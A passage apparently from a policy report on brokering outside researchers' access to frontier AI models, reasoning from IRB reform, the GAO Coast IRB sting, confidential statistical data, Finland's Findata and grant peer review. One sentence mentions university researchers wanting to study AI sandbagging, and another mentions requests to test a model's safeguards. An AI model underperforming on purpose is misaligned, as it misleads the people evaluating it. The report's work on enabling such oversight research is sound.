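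These rules deal with some obvious conflicts of interest, but Mondaq's summary mentions no central assignment of auditors, pooled payment or limit on market concentration. A developer could apparently still choose its auditor and decline to hire it again. The annual reports on funding would at least help outsiders see how much an auditor depends on one company. The laws also concern compliance audits, so a broker that only arranged access for university researchers might fall outside them.

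On 18 September Newsom ordered the state to move faster. It must publish the criteria for official status by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. The order also set a deadline of 16 November 2026 for recommendations on whether to place verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. If California made such placements compulsory, how the organisations are chosen would matter much more, because developers could no longer decline an audit but might still be able to pick a lenient auditor.

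The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write AI testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's account of the bill covers those requirements but mentions no rules on auditors' independence or market concentration. The Republican Jay Obernolte supports the bill, and the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September 2026, but it had not become law as of early October. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations often do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. If developers must buy an audit and can choose the auditor, an undemanding one will appeal to them.

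## One ethics board per study: the American experience

In the United States, researchers who want to test a drug or device on people generally need permission first from an institutional review board (IRB). The board checks that the risks to participants are reasonable and that people will understand what they are agreeing to. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. Its job is more like a broker's hazard check than the broker's merit review.

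Congress required ethics boards for federally funded health research in 1974, two years after the press exposed the Tuskegee study. Government doctors in that study had followed hundreds of African American men, some of whom had syphilis, without offering them penicillin. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, counted about 2,300 active boards, more than half of them at universities. Over the past decade the government has cut the number of boards that review each study, but it has left researchers many boards to choose from.

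### From many approvals to one

Traditionally, each hospital in a study used its own ethics board, so a trial at 20 hospitals could need 20 approvals. A board's refusal kept the trial out of only that hospital.

Suppose 20 hospitals each have their own board, and each board independently approves a sound trial with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.05. The sound trial will run at 18 hospitals on average, but all 20 will approve it only 12% of the time. The dangerous trial will run at one hospital on average, and there is a 64% chance that it runs somewhere. If one board decides for everyone, the averages stay the same, but each trial runs at all 20 hospitals or none, and the dangerous one has a 5% chance of running. Mistakes are therefore rarer with a single board, but each one affects every hospital.

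This example leaves out the work of repeating the review 20 times. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, which describes an online system for sharing reviews, cites research that found separate reviews burdensome, duplicative and sometimes contradictory. Separate reviews may not make participants safer either. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* recounts Jerry Menikoff's 2010 argument that having many boards spreads responsibility too thinly, presumably because each board can assume that another has looked carefully.

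In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, recommended using a single ethics board for each multi-site trial. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later complained that "too few institutions" were doing so, according to RAPS's *NIH Finalizes Single IRB Policy*. NIH then required the multi-site studies it funds to use a single board from 2018. In 2020 the Common Rule, a set of regulations that many federal agencies share, began requiring one for most federally supported research involving several institutions.

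The FDA proposed a similar requirement in *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022). It would cover drug and device trials, even those that private companies fund. WCG's *Demystifying FDA Processes* gave January 2026 as the expected date for a final rule but warned that the date could slip, and it is unclear whether the FDA met it. WCG runs review boards and would probably gain business from the change.

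Hospitals had to trust an outside board, and many feared being held responsible for its mistakes. From 2009 the Office for Human Research Protections, part of the federal health department, made clear that it would hold the board responsible for the board's own violations. Several of the experts and boards that GAO interviewed said this made hospitals more willing to hand over reviews. Hospitals that do so sign a reliance agreement, which sets out what the board will do and what remains the hospital's job.

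These changes let one board decide for each study, and many boards can compete to be that board. No single national board reviews every study, and the rules don't send a study to several boards and let it proceed if any one approves. Under the FDA's proposal, the sponsor, usually the company developing the product, would choose the board, and a hospital that disliked the choice could only stay out of the trial. DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency* presents this shift of power from hospitals to sponsors as a benefit because sponsors could start trials faster. But boards would also have to please sponsors to get work.

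### How much time and money the old system used

Separate reviews were sometimes quick and consistent. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval in the Implementation of an Improvement Research Study* followed one study through the boards of 14 sites. On average, a site took 45 days to submit its application, the board took 14 days to approve it, and the site took another 30 days to start. Board review took up only about a sixth of that time. The boards treated the study similarly, which the researchers attributed partly to the kind of study it was.

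A network of genomics projects had more difficulty getting approval. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that approvals took between 11 and 90 business days, with a median of 32, and that boards requested between zero and 11 revisions. Another protocol still had no approval after seven months and two resubmissions. However, the sites were running different projects, so some of this variation may have been justified. The quickest approval also followed several years of discussions with the board's leaders.

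Review time seems to depend a good deal on the type of board. GAO cites a study of 263 boards in 2017 and 2018, in which reviews by a full board took about 25 days at government boards and 44 at university boards. In GAO's own small sample, two independent boards, which belong to no research institution, took about three weeks to give final approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about 18 weeks. University boards rely largely on unpaid staff with other jobs. Some of these boards try to improve a study's design as well as check whether it could hurt anyone, so applicants may be waiting for a merit review they did not ask for.

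Approval times leave out the studies that boards rejected. In *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards*, Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes of delay in 807 approved trials at five University of California campuses. A board could look fast in such data because it rejected difficult studies.

Apart from GAO's own sample, these measurements come from before the Common Rule began requiring single boards in 2020, and none compares reviews before and after the change. They suggest how much there was to save, but not how much the change saved. The change also costs money because hospitals have to negotiate agreements and rewrite their procedures. The FDA expects its own proposal to lead to at least $165 million of spending in at least one year.

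The biggest gap in the evidence is that we don't know whether having one board per study has affected participants' safety. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections had assessed how well boards protect participants, although the health department's inspector general had called for performance measures in 1998 and a presidential commission had made a similar recommendation in 2011. After the report, the agencies held several meetings about how to make such an assessment, but updates on the report's web page show that they adopted no new measure.

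### Two companies with most of the commercial work

In FDA data, which researchers submit voluntarily, independent boards' share of drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the rise by disrupting research at universities and hospitals, but GAO also found longer-term causes, including growth in industry-funded research, demand for faster reviews and the federal push towards single boards.

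Independent boards have meanwhile merged. In 2021, two companies, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or roughly 44% of all the drug research in the data. WCG formed in 2012 when two boards merged, and it had bought four more by the time of GAO's report. The two companies that formed Advarra in a similar merger in 2017 had already bought six boards between them, and Advarra had since bought another three. Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, owned both WCG and Advarra in 2022.

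Single-board rules probably favour large companies. A sponsor that needs one board for 50 hospitals will prefer a board those hospitals already know and have agreements with, and each new agreement makes that board more attractive to the next sponsor. Similarly, if most developers had signed agreements with one access broker, researchers would have little reason to use another, even if the rules allowed several.

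Most of the 11 experts GAO interviewed saw some risk in private investment, and three said for-profit boards may be more inclined to approve a study, and to do it quickly, to satisfy a client. But some of GAO's sources also said that investment had brought better training and more professional staff. A press release from the senators who requested the report, Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Government Watchdog Report Reveals Conflicts of Interest and Flawed Oversight* (2023), went further and said that a private equity takeover had made conflicts of interest worse. That may be right, but GAO was reporting people's concerns and had no measure of harm to participants that could test the claim.

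Five independent boards in GAO's sample tried to keep business interests out of their decisions by barring people who ran the company's business operations from serving as reviewers. Federal rules do not require this. They forbid individual members from reviewing studies in which they have a stake, but let boards set their own policy on conflicts involving the whole organisation. University boards face a similar conflict, because their universities want the research grants.

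Inspections are too rare to reveal much about quality. Between 2010 and 2021 the FDA averaged 133 a year and the Office for Human Research Protections about seven. About 7% of the FDA's inspections of independent boards found problems serious enough for official action, compared with 4% for all boards. However, the most common failings in its warning letters were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, which may reveal little about the quality of the boards' decisions.

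The FDA has since found that independent boards reviewed about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. There are few independent boards, which partly explains the low percentage, but inspectors should pay more attention to a board that reviews thousands of studies than to one that reviews ten. According to GAO's updates, the FDA now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

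### The Coast IRB sting

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* how GAO investigators had tested the system in 2008 and 2009. They invented a company and a medical device that surgeons would supposedly leave inside women after an operation to help them heal. They also forged a researcher's CV and medical licence, and sent a vague research plan to three independent boards.

One board unanimously approved the proposal after asking for small changes, including simpler language on the consent form. The board described the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely claimed that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, a claim the board could have checked in a public database. A second board asked for the results of the animal tests that the plan mentioned. A member of the third board called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen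 on this board".

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the fake protocol. Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through* (2009) reports that the FDA sent Coast a warning letter on 14 April 2009. According to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*, Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its existing ones.

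Coast's chief executive, Daniel Dueber, defended the company before Congress. Coast said in a statement, published by Applied Clinical Trials as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful* (2009), that GAO had singled it out without evidence of any crime and that no real client had ever defrauded it. Boards have to rely on applicants' honesty to some extent, but the other two boards saw that the device looked dangerous without knowing that the applicant was fake.

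We can't tell from the test how common lax boards were, because GAO picked three whose initial paperwork looked light. It does show that two careful boards provide little protection if a third will approve the same plan. A majority vote of the three would have stopped the device. A national board as careful as the second or third would also have stopped it, but if the national board had been like Coast, no study could have gone to a better one.

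The three boards disagreed about the science, where their expertise lay, but none questioned the forged CV or licence, so all three were wrong about the applicant's identity. This is a reason for access brokers to have specialists check each applicant's identity and credentials once, thoroughly, on behalf of all the brokers.

GAO also set up a fake review board and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. The health department had registered the fake board without checking whether it existed. Officials said three employees handled about 600 registrations and related applications a month, and that they would not consider extra checks worthwhile even with more resources. An official list of approved brokers would be worthless if nobody checked who was on it, and might help a bad broker look respectable.

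### Should the next board know about a refusal?

The health department's inspector general had warned in 1998 about a few cases in which sponsors or researchers, unhappy with one board, had moved to another without telling it about the first. The inspector general's office recommended requiring sponsors and researchers to disclose earlier reviews. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked for comments on the idea and stressed that the inspector general did not object to seeking a second opinion. The worry was that the second board might not know about the first one's concerns.

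In the notice, the FDA asked whether applicants should have to disclose unfavourable responses that fell short of refusal, such as demands for major changes. A rule limited to final refusals might have missed both of the critical boards in the later sting, because GAO withdrew its plan after their first comments. The FDA also asked how it would detect applicants who failed to disclose.

Disclosure can also do harm. If a prestigious university's board has turned a study down for a poor reason, the next board may refuse it too, to be safe. The FDA called this a "defensive" decision. Disclosure might therefore need to include the reasons for a decision and the expertise of the people who made it, but that would mean more paperwork for every board.

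The FDA dropped the idea four years later. *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) says the agency received 55 comments. Most commenters had little or no first-hand knowledge of shopping and did not think it was a significant problem. Many worried about delays and the work of exchanging information between boards. The Office for Human Research Protections also had no reason to think shopping happened regularly. The FDA concluded that shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

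This is weak evidence that shopping was rare, because a board that isn't told about an earlier refusal will have no first-hand knowledge of it, and the sponsors who do know have little reason to write in. The objection about workload is more convincing, because thousands of boards would have had to exchange records.

### One broker per project

For model access, developers would have the role that hospitals have in the American system. A team that wanted to compare models from five developers would apply to one broker, and each developer would sign an agreement to rely on that broker's review. Different teams could use different brokers. A developer could still decline to take part, as a hospital can, but it would not need to repeat the whole review. The hospitals' experience suggests that developers would want to know in advance who is liable if the broker makes a mistake.

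A wrong approval could also give a dangerous team access to five developers' models at once. It would be sensible for each developer to keep an extra security check for the most sensitive access and use the simpler arrangement for ordinary queries. Somebody also has to choose the broker, and random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would be safer than letting researchers choose.

Refused teams could go to another broker as long as the new one could see the earlier decision. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, three brokers that could not see one another's refusals admitted about 954 sound projects and 2.9 hazardous ones. Suppose that seeing a refusal makes later brokers more careful, so that they pass 1% of hazardous projects instead of 5%, and 60% of sound ones instead of 70%. The three would then admit about 933 sound projects and 1.4 hazardous ones, which looks like a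 good trade. But if later brokers mostly copied the first refusal and passed only 10% of the sound projects they saw, the three would admit about 742 sound projects, not far above the 686 that a single broker admits.

A shared register would work better than relying on applicants to disclose bad reviews. Brokers could record each application on arrival, so that a team could not hide a bad review by withdrawing, and add the reasons for each decision. With three or four brokers, keeping the register up to date would be a much smaller job than the one the FDA contemplated. Reviewers could see earlier hazard concerns from the start, but judge a project's merit themselves before reading anyone else's view of it.

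## Access to confidential data: shared forms, single authorities and rival platforms

Like AI developers, government agencies and drug companies that hold confidential records control what researchers want and take the blame if it leaks. Sixteen American statistical agencies share one application form but decide separately. Finland gave many decisions about health records to a single authority. Drug companies release clinical trial data through several platforms.

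Suppose a university team wants to know whether a new arthritis drug helps people stay in work. It could look in American health and employment records, Finnish hospital records, or the drug companies' own trials.

### One form, sixteen decisions

A researcher who wanted data from five American agencies used to need five websites and five applications, according to Nextgov's *16 Agencies Create One Confidential Data Process to Rule Them All* (2023). The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, known as the Evidence Act, required the agencies to adopt an identical process. Garnier (2026), in *One Front Door, Years in the Making*, lists the main parts of that process: a common form, common criteria, deadlines, a right of appeal and public reporting. The resulting Standard Application Process opened in December 2022.

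The arthritis team would start with a shared catalogue of more than 1,500 confidential datasets. It might choose a survey from the National Center for Health Statistics and employment records from the Census Bureau, and ask for both in one application.

NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) shows that the form is only partly standard. Both agencies would ask the team how its project benefits them. The Census Bureau wants researchers who have lived in the United States for three of the past five years, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis wants citizens. Projects can last up to 36 months at the health agency and up to 72 months at the Bureau of Justice Statistics.

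Each agency's staff then review the application. They have 12 weeks if the team wants data from one agency and 24 if it wants data from several, but time applicants spend making changes doesn't count, and agencies can ask for extensions. If the project needs both datasets, it can't go ahead if either agency refuses.

Madray's *The Standard Application Process* reports that the overall approval rate fell from 89% in July 2023 to 76% in September 2024. If each agency independently approved 76% of applications, a project that needed two approvals would succeed 58% of the time, and one that needed five would succeed 25% of the time. The actual rates may be higher because the agencies are supposed to work together on joint applications.

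The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the process, counted 1,191 applications by the end of 2025. Reviews took 75 days on average for one agency and 115 for several, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). The average was 196 days if a body outside the system, such as a state government, also had to agree. The common form clearly reduced researchers' paperwork, but these figures start in 2022, so they can't show whether it also made reviews faster.

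Researchers have made little use of the chance to combine data. Only 17 applications went to two or more agencies that own data. Perhaps few projects need data from more than one agency, but researchers also have trouble finding somewhere to combine it. The Federal Reserve Board, for example, offers its confidential data only at its Washington headquarters. NSF advises applicants to ask the agencies whether the datasets they want can be used in the same place.

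The common form also did not protect researchers when agencies ran short of staff. In 2025 four agencies paused reviews, postponed their application window or withdrew datasets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept open six datasets that attract about 80% of its applications, but suspended access to the rest and cancelled nearly all the projects using them. The statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) skipped its yearly application window and left projects it had approved in 2024 on hold, because a hiring freeze prevented it from bringing the researchers in. NCSES reports that the agencies had to notify applicants and send regular updates to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the process. Applications fell from roughly 450 in 2023 to 317 in 2025.

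A new portal replaced the old one in June 2026, with the same agencies, catalogue and application. That month the education statistics agency and the IRS division were still closed to new applicants. Other agencies remained open, but they couldn't supply the data those two held. Similarly, if Anthropic stopped admitting researchers, a common form would not help anyone who needed to study Claude.

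For every refused application, the American agencies must publish the datasets requested and the criteria the proposal failed to meet, but not the researchers' names. This rule would be easy to copy. It would provide less than the shared register of refusals that brokers would need, but it would be an improvement for AI researchers, who now have no right to an explanation.

### Shared rooms

Once both agencies have approved the project, the arthritis team could work in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, one of a network of secure rooms that the Census Bureau runs at universities and other partner institutions. Each member would first have to pass a background investigation and swear an oath of confidentiality. Anyone who broke the oath would face the same legal penalties as a Census employee.

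The data stay on the Bureau's servers, and researchers reach them from computers in the guarded room. Staff check all results before anyone can take them away. The Bureau has offered remote access to some projects since 2019, but for most of the network's history researchers had to come in person.

This layout makes additional rooms fairly cheap. *How Does Data Access Shape Science* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) cites an estimate that the network cost over $7 million to maintain in 2021. With about 31 centers, that is roughly $230,000 each, excluding rent and set-up costs. The natural-monopoly argument is therefore weak for the rooms, though it may be strong for the servers behind them. Frontier models need stronger protection than business surveys, but a similar network might suit researchers who only need a model's activations.

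By law, the Census Bureau can open its data only to projects that benefit its own programmes. Applicants choose from 13 kinds of benefit, such as improving data quality or developing better survey weights. NSF warns that many researchers find it hard to write an acceptable benefit statement, and recommends asking a center's administrator for help.

An AI company with a similar rule could turn away research that served the public but embarrassed the company, depending on what counted as a benefit. The Census list includes evaluating the Bureau's concepts and practices, so a project can qualify by finding fault with them. A broker could insist that finding a dangerous flaw in a model counts as a benefit to its developer.

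### What happened when a center opened nearby

Nagaraj and Tranchero studied the publications of 10,060 empirical economists at American institutions between 1990 and 2019. They compared economists whose university gained a research data center with similar economists elsewhere, before and after the center opened. They controlled for lasting differences between individuals and for trends among universities of similar standing.

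The economists each published an average of 0.005 papers a year using data from the centers. A center on campus more than doubled this, adding about 0.006, or one extra paper every five or six years in a department with 30 empirical economists. Publications in leading journals rose by 0.023 per economist a year, or 18%, which would give the same department about seven extra papers a decade. Policy documents also cited the economists' work more often.

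Even if every extra paper using the data had appeared in a leading journal, such papers would account for only about a quarter of the improvement. When Nagaraj and Tranchero left out everyone who had used the data, the gains shrank by only 21% to 25%. They think the centers mainly helped other economists by exposing them to new topics and methods. This explanation is supported by their finding that only researchers who cited work done with the data or had colleagues who used it showed gains.

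The effect is probably real, and not the result of something else that arrived with the centers, such as money for empirical research. Publication rates were flat before the openings, and theoretical economists, who had little use for the data, saw no gain. The timing of the openings also depended a good deal on chance and geography. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for the centers, wanted to spread them around the country, and Stanford did not get one until 2010 because Berkeley was nearby. This evidence does not rule out every other explanation.

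Distance mattered a great deal, even though economists could travel or find a co-author with access. The benefits of a center faded with distance even among the universities that jointly ran it. About 79% of the economists in the study never had a center at their own institution, and distance was a bigger obstacle for those at less prestigious universities. Access is still unequal. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) finds that most users of the data are established researchers at prestigious institutions.

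The Census Bureau achieved these gains by opening more rooms, not by creating rival gatekeepers, and it kept control over who could use its data. A single AI access broker could open several sites too. With only one site, in San Francisco for example, it might serve mostly people who live nearby, even if it admitted applicants from everywhere on equal terms. Local sites could also help researchers who never apply, if they learn from colleagues what deeper access makes possible.

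### Finland's single authority

Finland's health and social registers cover nearly the whole population, and a personal identity code links the registers. Researchers don't need patients' consent to use them. Access was difficult because many bodies held the records, and each had its own procedure.

A 2019 Finnish law created a single permit authority, Findata. Sitra, the national innovation fund that helped prepare the new system, expected it to make work smoother for researchers and businesses (Sitra, 2019). According to Suomi.fi, the government's public-services website, Findata issues the permit when a project combines registers from several holders or uses records from private health providers.

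If the arthritis team wanted records from four Finnish hospital regions, it would therefore make one application to Findata. The regions would still extract the data, and the team would have to analyse them in an audited secure computing environment. Although Finland had centralised the decision on access, it had seven of these environments in 2023.

Findata was slow at first, with waits of up to 14 months according to TEHDAS (2023), a factsheet from a European project on sharing health data. By 2022 it was checking applications within a week and deciding them in three to four months on average. An organisation that controlled all the data a project needed took about two to three months to decide.

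This doesn't necessarily mean that Findata was slower for the projects it was meant to help. If the team had to apply to its four regions one after another, at two and a half months each, it would wait ten months, compared with three and a half through Findata. If the team could apply to all four at once, it would wait only as long as the slowest region took, and Findata would save it three forms but perhaps no time.

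A single office can also delay everyone. If it receives 40 applications a month and can handle 30, then after a year 120 are waiting, and a new applicant has to wait four months before anyone opens the file. If one of four separate offices had the same problem, only its own applicants would be delayed. Any new authority will probably have some trouble at first, which is a reason to build up its staff before closing the old routes.

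Researchers also complain about fees. Findata charges a fixed amount for the permit and an hourly rate for managing data, while the bodies that hold the records charge for extracting them. TEHDAS reports that about 87% of the access fees go to the data holders and 13% to Findata, so even a free permit would leave most of the cost. *Data access authorisations*, from the Finnish medicines agency Fimea, states that applicants must also arrange and pay for the secure environment.

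Quantify Research, a company that runs studies with such data, has called for clear deadlines and for fees in line with those elsewhere in the Nordic countries. It would profit from both, but its complaint about delay is consistent with the TEHDAS figures.

The new system may have reduced the amount of research. In *European health regulations reduce registry-based research*, Brück, Sanmark and colleagues (2024) counted the study permits approved by Finnish university hospitals between 2014 and 2023 and by Findata between 2020 and 2023. They concluded that the regulations reduce registry-based research. They were interested in Finland because the European Union had proposed similar rules for the whole bloc.

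It is hard to say how much of any fall was due to having a single authority. The Finnish law also introduced strict rules on secure computing, and it took effect in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals. If the security rules deterred researchers, returning the decisions to hospitals would not bring them all back.

Findata's director, Johanna Seppänen, says the law is meant both to streamline the use of health data and to secure it, and stresses that data security is a basis for trust. On that view, losing some studies could be acceptable if the data is better protected. But the loss would be harder to justify if the missing studies posed little risk and researchers dropped them only because of the paperwork.

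Finland has since loosened the system. After a 2026 amendment, clinical studies no longer need a permit under the law to use registry data, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data*. *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use*, by the Finnish law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, describes a further option, in which a researcher who needs data from several of the regions that run Finnish health care could apply to them directly instead of to Findata.

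The arthritis team could then choose whichever route was quicker. This kind of competition is less likely to lead researchers to shop for a lenient reviewer than competition between brokers, because each region is responsible for its own records. It also gives Findata a reason to be prompt.

### Rival platforms for clinical trials

Drug companies have no single authority to deal with, so they list their trials on platforms that take requests from outside researchers. Vivli, which opened in 2018, had 59 contributors and 8,711 studies by October 2026. The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project has provided Johnson & Johnson's records since 2013, according to Olena's *Data Sharing in Action*, and lists over 500 trials, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com was the first and largest platform when So and Knoppers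 studied it in *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data*, with more than 3,000 trials from 13 companies and other sponsors, including GlaxoSmithKline, Novartis and Roche.

The platforms compete for companies' data more than for researchers. A company chooses where to list a trial, so a team that one platform turns down generally can't get the same records from another.

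If the arthritis team wanted data from two companies' trials on Vivli, it could request both sets through the same platform. But Vivli has each request reviewed according to the contributor's requirements, so the companies keep a good deal of control. According to Applied Clinical Trials, platforms commonly check that the data are available and then ask independent experts or their own members to judge the science. The team would sign an agreement before getting the data, and would usually work in Vivli's secure environment unless it had permission to download them.

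*Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (Clinical Research News, 2022) reported that Vivli had received about 621 requests by November 2022, and had approved 342 and denied 62. By 1 October 2026, Vivli (2026) had received 2,233 requests, and had approved 1,054 and denied 281. It had therefore approved about 79% of the requests it had either approved or denied, similar to the American agencies' 76%.

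However, researchers had withdrawn another 865 requests, so approvals made up only 47% of everything submitted. (The categories overlap, since they add up to more than the total.) Some researchers may have found better data or changed their plans, while others may have tired of waiting. The American agencies leave withdrawn applications out of their statistics, including those that the system withdraws automatically after six months of inactivity. An AI access broker should report its withdrawals and ask applicants why they withdrew, because it could have a high approval rate even if its paperwork drove people away.

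Vivli's *Reasons for Denial of Data Requests* lists, under the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, a denied proposal to measure how easily someone could identify patients in anonymised trial data. Such a study could help platforms protect patients, but it could also show a malicious person where the protections are weak. An AI broker would face a similar problem with requests to test a model's safeguards. In both cases, the company that owns the data or the model may see the risk more readily than the benefit.

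### Combining data across platforms

Researchers often want data from more than one trial. Vivli reports that researchers accessed 5,566 studies under 1,099 signed agreements, about five per agreement. In 2014, ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com began accepting proposals that covered several sponsors, and 135 of the next 735 proposals did so.

It is harder when the trials are on different platforms. The arthritis team would need two approvals and two agreements, and perhaps different paperwork for each. So and Knoppers found, for instance, that platforms had not agreed on whether applicants need approval from a local ethics board. The team's records might also end up split between two secure environments. Vivli lets researchers bring in outside data on request, but this only helps if the other platform allows its data to leave.

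The team could instead analyse each set where it is and combine the results. Suppose the drug gives patients four extra weeks of work a year in one trial, with a standard error of 1, and six weeks in another, with a standard error of 2. The usual method weights each result by one over its squared standard error, so the weights are 1 and 0.25. The combined estimate is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.25) / 1.25 = 4.4 weeks. This works well for an average effect but less well for a rare side effect, because each platform may hold only one or two cases.

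### What an access broker should centralise

These systems centralised different things:

| System | Application | Decision | Place of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Application Process | One form for 16 agencies | Each agency decides on its own data | Varies by agency |
| Research data centers | Now the same common form | The Census Bureau, with other agencies for their own data | Many rooms connected to one set of servers |
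| Findata | One application | One authority for combined data | Several audited environments |
| Vivli | One request system | Review follows each company's requirements | One secure environment, with some downloads |

The common form is the easiest of these to copy. Developers could accept one without giving up any control, and the three university researchers who wanted to study sandbagging would no longer have to find out whom to ask at each company. But even in 2025, the American agencies took 53 days on average to review a single-agency application, which would be too slow for many tests of an unreleased model. Developers and brokers would need much shorter deadlines, or would have to approve teams before a model was ready.

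Centralising the decision is riskier. In Finland it replaced several approvals with one, but it also put every project that combined data from several organisations in the same queue. The law at least let Findata issue permits for other organisations' data. An AI broker without that power, or without reliance agreements like those American hospitals sign, could spend three months approving a team, only for the developer to start its own review.

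The research data centers offer the clearest evidence of a gain, which came from bringing secure rooms closer to researchers. Shared premises also help with medical and economic records, because a researcher linking a patient's hospital records to their earnings has to bring both sets of data together. AI research rarely needs this. A team comparing models from five developers can usually run the same test at each company and put the scores in one table. It would need the models in one place, or securely connected, mainly for experiments in which they interact.

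## Peer review, concentrated funding and caution

A broker that decides which projects deserve access does much the same job as a research funder, and researchers have studied funders' decisions for decades. Critics complain that reviewers favour safe proposals over unusual ones, and that one dominant funder makes this worse. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, if reviewers everywhere dislike unusual work, adding funders may only mean that unusual proposals are rejected more times.

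### Do reviewers mark down unusual projects?

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They randomly assigned 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases to 142 accomplished researchers. Each researcher scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

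To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for topic, length and the applicant's publication record. A little novelty raised scores, and it was mainly the most novel fifth that scored lower.

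Random assignment does not settle whether this penalty is unfair. It kept reviewers from choosing their proposals, but nobody can make a proposal more novel without changing other things about it. Boudreau and colleagues found that extra controls barely changed the estimate, but they could not rule out that very novel projects turn out worse on average.

*An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* varied how risky a proposal was. On a scale where 1 is best, the average overall score worsened from 1.95 for the control version to 3.49 when the approach was risky, and to 4.03 when the investigator was risky too. The innovation scores barely changed, so reviewers could recognise that an idea was just as innovative and still score the risky version much worse overall. Scoring this way is a poor method for finding the few risky projects that would succeed, though it may be sensible if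 the approach is unlikely to work.

In Boudreau and colleagues' study, reviewers also scored the proposals closest to their own expertise about a point lower than the most distant ones, probably because specialists see more faults. Random assignment makes this finding more secure. A broker that sent interpretability proposals to interpretability researchers and all others to generalists could therefore unintentionally score interpretability proposals lower.

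Reviewers may become more negative when they see one another's scores. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in two medical research competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw invented scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could then change their own. They lowered their scores by 0.73 points on average after seeing lower ones, but raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones.

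The gap was smaller among proposals with middling first scores. This is the fairest comparison because those reviewers could have seen either higher or lower scores. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores moved theirs down by about 0.66 points, and those who saw higher scores moved theirs up by about 0.50. Reviewers who saw lower scores also wrote more about the proposal's merits and faults when explaining their decision, often pointing to weaknesses.

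Lane and colleagues did not test whether novel proposals suffered more than others, but a project with one great strength and an obvious weakness would probably do badly if each reviewer's criticism led the others to look for more faults. Their results support the earlier suggestion that a second broker should judge a project's merit before reading the first broker's verdict.

### How much reviewers disagree

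Reviewers can also reject good projects by chance. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications using a procedure closely modeled on the NIH's. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

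This result probably exaggerates the problem, because the sample contained only strong applications that had eventually won funding, and reviewers appear less consistent when applications are similar in quality. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to another biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. Agreement was often close to zero among the top-scoring applications alone. Across the full range, one reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.4, meaning that about 40% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the applications.

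*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, reports a lower figure. In 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the Research Council of Norway, where *r* was 0.23, the average of three reviews would have a reliability of 0.47, and it would take 11 reviews to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

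Persistent differences between reviewers, such as how strict they are, explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications, so retraining or replacing harsh reviewers would not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help more, though only modestly. Specialists also disagreed more than general panel members, although the funders may have sent them the hardest cases.

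*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship programme, but its procedures and statistics differ too much from those of the other studies to compare them directly.

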